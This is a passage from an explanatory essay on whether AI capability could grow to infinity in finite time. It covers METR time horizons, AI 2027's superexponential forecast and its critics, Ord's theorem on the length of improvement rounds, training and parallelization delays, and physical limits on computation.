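Between the third row and the last, success on a day's work rises by six percentage points, while the horizon goes from three years to infinity. The system in the last row still fails on one task in ten. By definition, an infinite horizon only requires the success rate to stay above 50%, however long the task is. Ord describes it as perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, which is more than the definition requires.

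### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027* is a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. One of the studies behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The study's simpler method extended the trend in the 80% time horizon. It started from 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used a doubling time of 4.5 months.

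They gave a probability of 40% to 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time to infinity is then

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. This is again the standard equation, with p at about 1.15.

| 80% time horizon | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Months, if each doubling takes 10% less time |
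|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 22.5 | 18 |
| 1.5 months of work | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 years of work | 103 | 41 |
| A trillion years of work | 238 | 44.8 |
| Infinite | never | 45 |

Lifland and Jurkovic stopped their calculation at the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, about a month and a half for Jurkovic and ten years for Lifland, so they did not forecast an infinite horizon. But the superexponential curve reaches a ten-year horizon after 82% of the time it takes to reach an infinite one. Their full model also let AI speed up AI research, which brought all these dates forward.

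### A critic and a reply

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the time to infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. It is always the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. A system that starts with a horizon of one nanosecond reaches infinity in the same 45 months. When a Reddit user set the simulation's starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still only 2035.

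The 10% was a guess, and the first version of the model did not allow for any uncertainty in it. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the model would reach infinity in 90 months, and at 15% it would do so in 30.

Titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, which then had 11 points. Each curve had three adjustable parameters, and both fitted about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months for that year.

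*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which the AI 2027 team published late in 2025, acknowledged that many curves fit the data and that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic had found moved Lifland's median date in this model from August 2027 to November 2029.

They rejected the nanosecond argument because they think the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the system already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling too. If each doubling has always taken 10% less time than the one before, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling and 163 years to reach an infinite horizon. This is a good answer for very short horizons, but it does not help with very long ones, where raising the required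 horizon from ten years of work to a trillion years delays the forecast by only eight months.

The team could accept that because they expect the horizon to actually become infinite. Titotal had found this idea unreasonable, taking an infinite horizon to mean completing a task that would occupy a person forever. The *Response* defines a task's length by how long it takes people, not by how hard it is in itself. Any system that does at least as well as people on tasks of every length therefore has an infinite horizon, even if it fails at everything people cannot do.

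Such a system need not be cleverer than a person. The team imagine human programmers who work 100 times faster than normal, so they can make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary programmer takes to make one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and they can recognise a success, they complete the task 87% of the time. If that holds for tasks of every length, their 80% horizon is infinite.

If AI systems overtake people at every length of task after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must become infinite at that point. But it could grow exponentially until shortly before then and shoot up at the end, so each doubling need not be 10% easier than the last. The team call such a late jump conceivable but unlikely. They expect acceleration to start earlier because very long projects all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on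 separate pieces of knowledge. This intuition about skills is plausible, but it doesn't lead to a particular number, such as 10%.

### From a date to an amount of progress

The team's next model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), still assumes by default that the horizon will "eventually shoot to infinity", though users can choose an exponential trend instead. The horizon now depends on effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, rather than directly on the date. According to the *Response*, each doubling of the horizon needs about 8% less growth in effective compute than the last, with growth measured in powers of ten. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after about 12.5 times the growth that the first doubling needs. When that happens depends on how fast companies can add chips and improve software, and the model allows for slower future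 growth in chips, investment and hiring.

The infinity also matters less in this model, which uses the time horizon only to estimate when AI can do all of a company's coding. After that, the model tracks how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and their abilities level off as they approach the limits of intelligence. The AI Futures Project predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than in its earlier model, mainly because it expected AI to help less before then.

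The team also doubts that every measure of AI ability will accelerate as the time horizon does, which fits the idea of a coordinate singularity well. Their best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, will rise by the same amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute. When the horizon becomes infinite, the index would be only somewhat higher than before.

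### Where measured horizons stand

The highest measured horizons have reached the limit of what METR's tasks could test. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned that those tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. The table of b values shows why. A system that completes 76% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 81 hours, and one that completes 84% has a horizon of more than three years. On a test with 25 eight-hour tasks, the second system would complete only two more than the first.

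METR's results also depend on which tasks it includes. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the horizons of the 14 systems it retested changed, though generally within the earlier margins of error.

Doublings of the time horizon at different lengths may not be comparable either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people need. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where difficulty barely rises with length, the horizon can grow quickly without the system improving any faster than before. If difficulty stopped rising for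 all tasks above some length, the horizon would become infinite as soon as a system could handle tasks of that length, but Fithian found no levelling off among the longest tasks tested.

In November 2026, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but AI systems did worse on work that requires judgment. METR also asked the systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

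Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares AI 2027's forecast and an extension of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either forecast implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and much real work can't be marked that way.

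### What infinite intelligence could mean

An infinite time horizon would still matter a lot. A company could give an AI system a software project of any length and expect it to succeed at least half the time, or 80% of the time on the stricter measure. But Ord thinks such a system could lack abilities that the tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning from a few examples. Other systems could also be far better at the skills the tasks test, solving harder problems with much less computation.

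No other measure gives "infinite intelligence" a clear meaning, because researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Most benchmarks measure how many tasks a system can do, and a perfect score on a finite test is finite. Ord contrasts this approach with AI researcher François Chollet's view that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On that view, a system would be infinitely intelligent if it needed no data or computing to learn a skill.

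Even if researchers agreed on what to measure and could rank every possible AI system by intelligence, they would still have to choose a scale. One researcher might propose a score A that rises without limit. Another could use A/(1 + A), which puts the systems in the same order but never exceeds 1. A score of 9 becomes 0.9, 99 becomes 0.99, and infinity becomes 1. If they agree only on the ranking, neither scale is more correct, and the question of whether intelligence becomes infinite has no answer.

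Rescaling does not fix a forecast of infinitely many people or unlimited goods, because people and goods can be counted. Nor does it make infinite efficiency possible. The inverse of efficiency, the computing needed for each task, stays finite but falls to zero at the blow-up date, and no machine can work without computing. A failure rate of zero is harmless by comparison, because a machine can work without failing. Whether an infinity is harmless therefore depends on whether the state it describes is possible, as well as on whether some other scale keeps it finite.

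A harmless infinity may also do little to drive an intelligence explosion. Ord observes that the time horizon and the mean time between failures measure duration rather than speed. An AI system with an infinite horizon could take on a research project of any length, but the project would still take time, and so would training the improved system it produced.

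## How long one round of improvement must take

A new AI system cannot speed up research until a lab has trained it, tested it and put it to work. The standard equation leaves out this wait, so every gain in A speeds up progress immediately. Ord shows that including the wait makes infinity much harder to reach.

Suppose A starts at 1 and gains A² a month. If the gains arrive continuously, this is the standard equation with p = 2, and A becomes infinite at the end of the first month. If each month's gain arrives all at once at the end of the month, A is only 2 after one month, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five months, about 3.3 million. This growth is double-exponential, but A is finite on every date. A stronger feedback loop would not make A infinite either, because only finitely many months pass before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

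Many feedback loops work in rounds like this. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time sound takes to cross the gap. People often don't hear steps this short, and a continuous equation describes the howl well enough. By contrast, one round of AI research can take months or years.

### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

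Ord calls the time one round takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He lets it vary from round to round and asks when A can still become infinite on a finite date. His singularity theorem gives two conditions, and A has to meet both:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

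If the lengths of the rounds have a finite total and the gains in A do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and A passes every level before then. If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make A infinite. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below some ceiling however many rounds there are. Ord calls the requirement that the lengths have a finite total the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a short journey into infinitely many steps.

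A loop that fails one condition cannot make up for it by doing very well on the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n as long as round 1 and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 as long as round 1 and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop reaches infinity in finite time. Its round lengths add up to a finite total, while its gains add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit. The first loop's round lengths follow that same unlimited sum, so its rounds take infinitely long in total.

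If the first round took a month, anyone living through these explosions would worry far more about the loop with enormous gains, even though it has no blow-up date. In that loop, A goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in just over two months. The loop with tiny gains becomes infinite after about eight years and five months. It has gained only 10 after nine and a half months and 100 after more than five years, and its gain reaches 1,000 about three hours before it becomes infinite.

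### Generation time and doubling time

Researchers usually report doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the size of its gain. A loop that doubles A every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples A every two months, but each of its rounds takes half as long.

In the example with monthly gains of A², the doubling time is a month in the first round and under three days in the fifth, and keeps falling towards zero. The generation time is always a month, so A never becomes infinite. A doubling time that falls towards zero shows that growth is superexponential, but not that rounds are getting shorter.

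Most published figures on AI progress, such as the doubling times of METR's time horizon and of software efficiency, therefore don't measure the generation time, which is the length of one round of improvement. They also combine gains from many overlapping projects, each with its own rounds. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage of training) and for the training that follows it.

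### A one-month minimum

In the 19-month calculation for AI research, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 24% less time than the one before. Suppose each doubling is one round and no round can take less than a month.

| Doublings so far | Months from start, no minimum | Months from start, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 18.2 |
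| 20 | 18.9 | 29.2 |
| 30 | 19.0 | 39.2 |
| Infinitely many | 19.0 | never |

The minimum doesn't affect the first six rounds, and it lengthens the seventh by only about three days. At month 19, when the original model gives infinite software quality, the model with the minimum has completed nine doublings, so software quality is 512 times its starting level. The tenth doubling is a week away. From then on, software quality grows exponentially, about 4,000-fold a year.

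If each round must take at least three months, about the length of a large training run, there are only five doublings by month 19, compared with four under steady growth at the starting pace. A three-month minimum therefore removes most of the acceleration, which a one-month minimum leaves largely in place.

The example also assumes that every round exactly doubles software quality. A larger workforce might improve the software more in each round, even if it could not shorten the round.

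### A fixed delay before improvements take effect

Li and colleagues let the gains grow in this way and assume that every improvement takes a fixed time to deploy. The size of the research workforce therefore depends on how good the software was some months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good it is now. They prove that with any fixed delay, however short, software quality never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r.

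To see why, suppose the delay is three months. Research done from January through March then depends on the software that existed from October through December. That software had finite quality, so the workforce and the progress it makes are finite too. Software quality is therefore still finite at the end of March, and the same argument applies to the next three months.

Growth is still extremely fast in the long run. With an r of 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had grown ten-billion-fold by the time this rate set in, it would reach 10^20 times its starting level about six months later and 10^40 times about six months after that.

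With the settings used by Li and colleagues and no delay, software quality becomes infinite after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay, it has risen only tenfold by then, less than the thirteenfold gain from steady growth at the starting rate, because at first the delay holds the workforce back while ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates later, and after three years software quality has risen several thousandfold, compared with 256-fold under steady growth.

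The proof applies only if every improvement involves a delay. Li and colleagues say it does not cover systems with a second feedback loop that works instantly. So whether it applies to a real lab depends on which parts of the work take time and whether the lab can do without them.

### What takes time in AI research

The most obvious delay is training. Chan and colleagues say a training run can take three months or more. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because longer runs would make little economic sense, and the trend would reach that limit in about 2027. A singularity requires runs to get shorter, but the trend is weak evidence about how short they could be. Labs have chosen longer runs because they produce better models, and a lab in a hurry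 could choose shorter ones.

Adding more researchers, human or artificial, does not necessarily shorten a round of improvement. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) uses the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over. Under the standard equation, enough researchers could double it in that time.

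Trammell describes two bottlenecks of this kind in AI research. The first is that experiments and training runs contain computations that must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to finish any one of them sooner. The second is that a million artificial researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. A lab can't avoid these bottlenecks by trying everything at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters has more possible settings than anyone could store.

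Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, the available technology sets a maximum amount of useful research, and any researchers beyond that add nothing. Switching from people to AI systems might raise the maximum a great deal in one jump, because new copies start out with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of education. After that, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

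- If it keeps up with the growth of the research workforce, the usual models are right and growth can still explode.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than technology in general, growth explodes more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising for ever.

Unlike a fixed delay, Trammell's limit can move as technology improves, and it doesn't always rule out infinity. He does not claim that it will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. The limit applies only to the benefit of having more researchers, so AI systems could still speed up research by getting better at choosing which experiments to run.

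Hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. That would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

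Improving the chips takes longer still. Chan and colleagues write that better hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, which is one reason they focus on software. Ord expects a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, to take decades. In the four-year example, AI engineers double computer speed in 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and so on, until it becomes infinite. If each new generation took at least a year just to build, computers would be only eight times faster after four years.

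The wait for more chips may also grow as labs get bigger. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to lead times. If current growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035. Such delays would slow the supply of computing to a software explosion, but wouldn't directly lengthen each round of software improvement.

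### Can labs avoid the wait for training?

Labs could shorten training on purpose. When researchers halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab normally uses the gain to train a more capable model. It could instead keep the ability the same and finish training in half the time. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, labels a rough research note, argues that this would be enough to keep progress accelerating.

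In the note's central estimate, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles if there is no retraining. With retraining it takes six doublings, because the lab uses one of them to halve the training time. Acceleration therefore takes only about 20% longer. The same reasoning, applied to the figures from Chan and colleagues, delays the predicted infinity from 19 months to about 25.

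This assumes that labs gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Forethought also modelled a more sudden change, in which AI takes over all the research when the latest training run still takes 100 or 30 days. At that point, software efficiency is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as today.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity, no retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
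|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining doubles or triples the time to infinity, and in some cases lengthens it slightly more. Part of the increase comes from having less computing for research, not from waiting. The version with retraining uses half of its computing for training, while the version without retraining uses all of it for research.

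These models still reach infinity because they set no minimum length for training. The note assumes that a lab can do enough of the training in parallel, and says that retraining could slow progress much more if it can't. Under Ord's theorem, if every round had to include a training run, any minimum length, even an hour, would remove the infinity. But an hour would hardly matter in practice, because if software quality doubled every hour, it would rise a millionfold in less than a day, and something other than the length of a round would then limit it.

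A lab could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running the same model take effect almost at once. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs could improve one model repeatedly this way, though they don't know how far that could go.

Ord doubts that an AI agent could improve very far by repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and organises its work. A round might take only seconds, but he expects the improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The loop would then fail the theorem's condition on gains, however short its rounds became. The loops with the most room for improvement, such as those that improve pretraining or chips, are also the slowest. This isn't a necessary relationship, and nobody has measured how much improvement each loop allows.

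### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum and each round then adds the same amount, growth becomes linear. If each round multiplies A by the same factor, growth becomes exponential, which he finds quite plausible. He describes how an intelligence explosion might then unfold:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
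2. AI takes over more and more of the work. The rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises and growth is superexponential.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the example with a one-month minimum, growth accelerates for 15 months, and then software quality doubles every month. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, software quality could not reach it before month 29, ten months after it becomes infinite in the original model.

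A hyperbola could fit growth in the second phase well, especially if each round were shorter than the last by a constant percentage. But the hyperbola would reach infinity in a later phase, when growth no longer followed it. Ord adds that the growth rate would rise more and more slowly towards the end of the second phase, so the hyperbola would start to fit poorly before the rounds reached their minimum length.

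The explosion would still be fast. After three years, software quality in the one-month example is 67 million times its starting level, compared with 256 times if doublings had kept taking 4.5 months. Ord points out that progress could be dangerous even if AI research became only ten times faster and then stopped accelerating. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, while AI safety research and society's response might speed up much less.

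Long rounds could even worsen one danger of automated research. Ord worries that it will produce bigger jumps from one model to the next, so people lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. If training took three months no matter how many artificial researchers there were, the researchers could save up three months of discoveries for each new model. A lab with shorter rounds might make the same progress in smaller steps, with more chances to notice a problem and stop.

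## Physical and mathematical limits on computation and intelligence

Even if rounds of improvement could get shorter forever, the computers running them could not become infinitely fast, because physics limits the speed and memory of any computer of finite mass and size. These limits are so far above present hardware that they still allow enormous growth. Today's methods of building chips impose much lower limits, and some problems stay hard no matter how many chips are available.

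Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, is a useful yardstick. It draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation involves many smaller steps in logic gates, the groups of transistors that handle single bits. Switching a gate takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), so at 700 watts an H100 can switch at most about 7 × 10^18 gates a second.

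### Operations per second

To process information, a physical system has to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least

h/(4E)

seconds. Here h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy in joules above its lowest possible level. One joule allows about 6 × 10^33 changes a second if the system flips back and forth between two states. If it has to pass through a long series of different states, the maximum is half that.

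Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the theorem to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs a kilogram and fills a litre. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules. If the laptop used all of that energy to compute, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors would not raise the total speed, because each processor would run more slowly.

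Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the Sun's output. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

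The theorem is proven, but using it as a speed limit for computers assumes that each step of a calculation leads to a fully distinct state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that does not meet this assumption. Its state is a wave spread over much of the program, and the wave passes through only about three distinct states as it moves through the whole program. As programs get longer, the number of steps per second for each joule rises without limit. But the design uses a separate quantum bit to mark each step, so longer programs take up more space. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not limit speed, and that a limit also requires assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel.

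Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. His formula, mc²/h, gives about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for a kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd reports that critics found errors in the derivation, including a misreading of the uncertainty principle. The number is still a rough guide, since the later theorem gives a figure of similar size.

Both limits rise in proportion to mass, but too much mass in one place collapses into a black hole. *Physical limits on information processing* uses this to argue that a device's maximum speed grows only with the cube root of its volume, so doubling that maximum takes eight times the volume. A one-litre computer could reach about 10^77 operations a second, but it would weigh several times as much as the Earth. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) proposes that a computer performing one operation at a time is limited to about 10^43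 a second, whatever its mass. These arguments combine quantum mechanics with gravity, and physicists do not yet have a complete theory of the two together.

### Memory and signal delay

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on memory in the early 1980s. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's estimate for the ultimate laptop is much lower, about 2 × 10^31 bits, because he counts only the states of the radiation inside it.

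Bekenstein's limit on how much information an object can store depends on the object's size as well as its energy. A kilogram compressed into a black hole could hold only about 4 × 10^16 bits. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives a similar figure, 10^17 bits, as the most that a kilogram of any material can store, but Bekenstein's formula allows far more in a larger volume.

Bekenstein derived his formula from a thought experiment about black holes, and physicists have proved only some versions of it. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) notes that the limit can be violated under simple definitions of energy and entropy (the measure of information in the formula), while definitions proposed by Horacio Casini allow a rigorous proof of one version. *A Bekenstein-type bound in QFT* (2024) proves a related limit, but says that nobody has yet found a complete derivation of the original that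 doesn't rely on a particular model.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can work together. A signal needs at least a third of a nanosecond to cross a computer 10 centimetres wide. In that time, each bit in the ultimate laptop could flip about ten billion times, so distant parts of the laptop would have to work almost independently.

Real chips are already close to this limit. Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100. The chip is about 3 centimetres wide, so even a signal moving at the speed of light could cross it five or six times per cycle. At that speed, crossing a 300-metre-wide data centre would take about 1,800 cycles.

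This delay also sets a minimum generation time for any round of improvement that combines results from the whole machine. A third of a nanosecond would not noticeably slow research, but under Ord's singularity theorem any fixed minimum rules out reaching infinity in finite time. Shrinking the computer would shorten the delay, but only until the machine became a black hole and lost nearly all its memory.

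### The heat from erasing a bit

Most logic gates destroy information. An AND gate turns two bits into one, and outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, nobody can tell from the output which of three possible input pairs produced it. The missing information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least

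kT ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

To see what the limit means in practice, take a data centre with a one-gigawatt power supply. Jafari and colleagues subtract the power lost in conversion and cooling. Suppose that 90% of the supply gets through conversion, and that cooling uses a fifth of the rest. The chips then receive 720 megawatts, which allows

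720,000,000/(2.87 × 10^-21) ≈ 2.5 × 10^29 bit erasures a second

At 10^-16 joules per gate, today's chips could switch about 7 × 10^24 gates a second with the same power, 35,000 times fewer. The data centre could raise its limit by getting more power or running its chips colder, though the extra cooling would use power too.

A computer could also avoid erasing bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can perform any calculation using only reversible steps, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. Such a computer can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear its memory. This takes extra time and storage, but in principle the power supply recovers the energy it delivers to each gate.

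Lloyd points out that correcting an error in a reversible computer would still dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. If one operation in a million produced a one-bit error, the minimum energy per operation would be a millionth of Landauer's limit. A reversible computer could therefore do far more with a gigawatt, but its speed would still be finite, and the limits from energy, gravity and signal delay would also apply. Engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones, but Ho and colleagues say that mainstream processors would need a substantial redesign to use this approach.

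### How much better present chips can get

Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per operation = QN + CLNV²

Q is the energy to switch one transistor and N is the number of transistors switched. In the wire term, N is the number of wires charged, which they assume lies in the same range. C is the wires' capacitance per metre, L is their average length and V is the voltage.

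They put Q at 10 to 350 times Landauer's limit, because a transistor that used much less energy would make too many errors. For an operation on 4-bit numbers, N is between 30 and 3,000. They drew random values from ranges like these and got a maximum of about 4.7 × 10^15 such operations per joule.

That is about 200 times as efficient as an H100, after allowing for the extra energy that 16-bit operations need. The estimate is rough, and one standard deviation runs from about 40 to 1,000 times. Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would reach the central estimate about 21 years after the H100, in the mid-2040s. If the trend has continued since 2023, about a hundredfold improvement remains.

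This also limits how cheap computing can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and reached the central estimate while electricity prices stayed the same, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much computing as in 2023. The estimate excludes reversible chips, chips that compute with light, and designs that combine memory and processing, so a change of technology could raise the limit.

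Today's hardware is much closer to some limits than to others. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the comparison assumes an H100 weighs one kilogram.

| Limit | Value | Hardware compared | Gap in orders of magnitude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's maximum speed, 1 kg | 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second | 7 × 10^18 gate switches a second | 32 | Theorem proven, use as a speed limit assumed |
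| Bremermann's limit, 1 kg | 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second | 7 × 10^18 gate switches a second | 31 | Rough argument |
| Ordinary matter, 1 kg | 10^40 operations a second | 7 × 10^18 gate switches a second | 21 | Estimated |
| Bekenstein's limit, 1 kg in a litre | 1.6 × 10^42 bits | 8 × 10^12 bits in a one-terabyte drive | 29 | Some versions proven, general version conjectured |
| Landauer's limit at 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit | 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules per gate | 4.5 to 7.5 | Follows from standard physics, if the step is irreversible |
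| CMOS efficiency | 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule | 2.3 × 10^13 | 2.3 | Estimated |
| Light crossing an H100 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.55-nanosecond clock cycle | 0.8 | Established physics |

In an explosion, the limit on computer speed has little effect on when growth stops. In the four-year example, if speed can rise only 200-fold, the AI engineers complete seven doublings, the last one eleven days before the predicted infinity. If they start from an H100 and can reach Lloyd's limit, they complete 105 doublings, and the time left before the predicted infinity is shorter than light needs to cross a proton. Growth stops at almost the same date in both cases, but the second computer is about 3 × 10^29 times as fast.

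### The best possible algorithm

Hardware limits alone do not prevent an infinity in software. The 19-month calculation reaches infinity with a fixed number of chips. In the equations used by Jafari and colleagues, a cap on power rules out infinity only if the remaining feedback has a growth exponent of 1 or less. If the exponent is higher, a fixed number of bit erasures per second can still produce infinite capability.

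Software efficiency also has a ceiling, because every task takes some minimum amount of computing. A training run that now takes 10^26 operations must always use at least one, so it can become at most 10^26 times as efficient, a limit far too high to be useful.

For a few tasks, mathematicians know the minimum number of steps required. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and a standard method uses 19 million. No future method of this kind could cut that number by more than about 3%. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for training an AI system to a given level of ability, so researchers can only estimate how much more efficient training could become.

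### Problems that more computing barely helps

For some problems, the minimum amount of work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a circuit has n on-off inputs, testing every combination takes 2^n tests, so each extra input doubles the work. A computer at about Lloyd's limit, 10^32 times as fast as an H100, could test circuits with only about 106 more inputs in the same time. A circuit with 309 inputs needs about 10^93 tests. Bremermann calculated that a computer the size of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process only about 10^93 bits.

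A very intelligent machine might find faster methods for some problems but not all. Mathematicians have proved that for some problems, such as playing perfect chess on boards of any size, any method needs time that grows exponentially in the worst case. For many practical problems, such as finding an input that makes a circuit fail, most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists, but nobody has proved it.

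Even a proven worst-case limit may matter little in practice. Engineers design working chips without testing every combination of inputs, because they can check parts separately and test samples. Finding a good answer also often takes far less computing than finding a perfect one.

Chaotic systems limit prediction in a similar way, because small errors in the starting data grow exponentially and a faster computer cannot make up for them. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, halving the error in today's measurements extends the useful forecast by two days, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by only about 20 days.

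Mathematicians can prove that certain equations are chaotic, but it is less clear how far this applies to an economy or a war. Ord thinks other decision-makers can also make prediction intractable. A system that can act as well as predict may avoid part of the problem, just as a driver who can steer does not need to forecast every bump.

Other questions need new data. If two theories fit all existing observations equally well, no amount of thinking can show which is right. Someone has to do an experiment for which the theories predict different results, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years.

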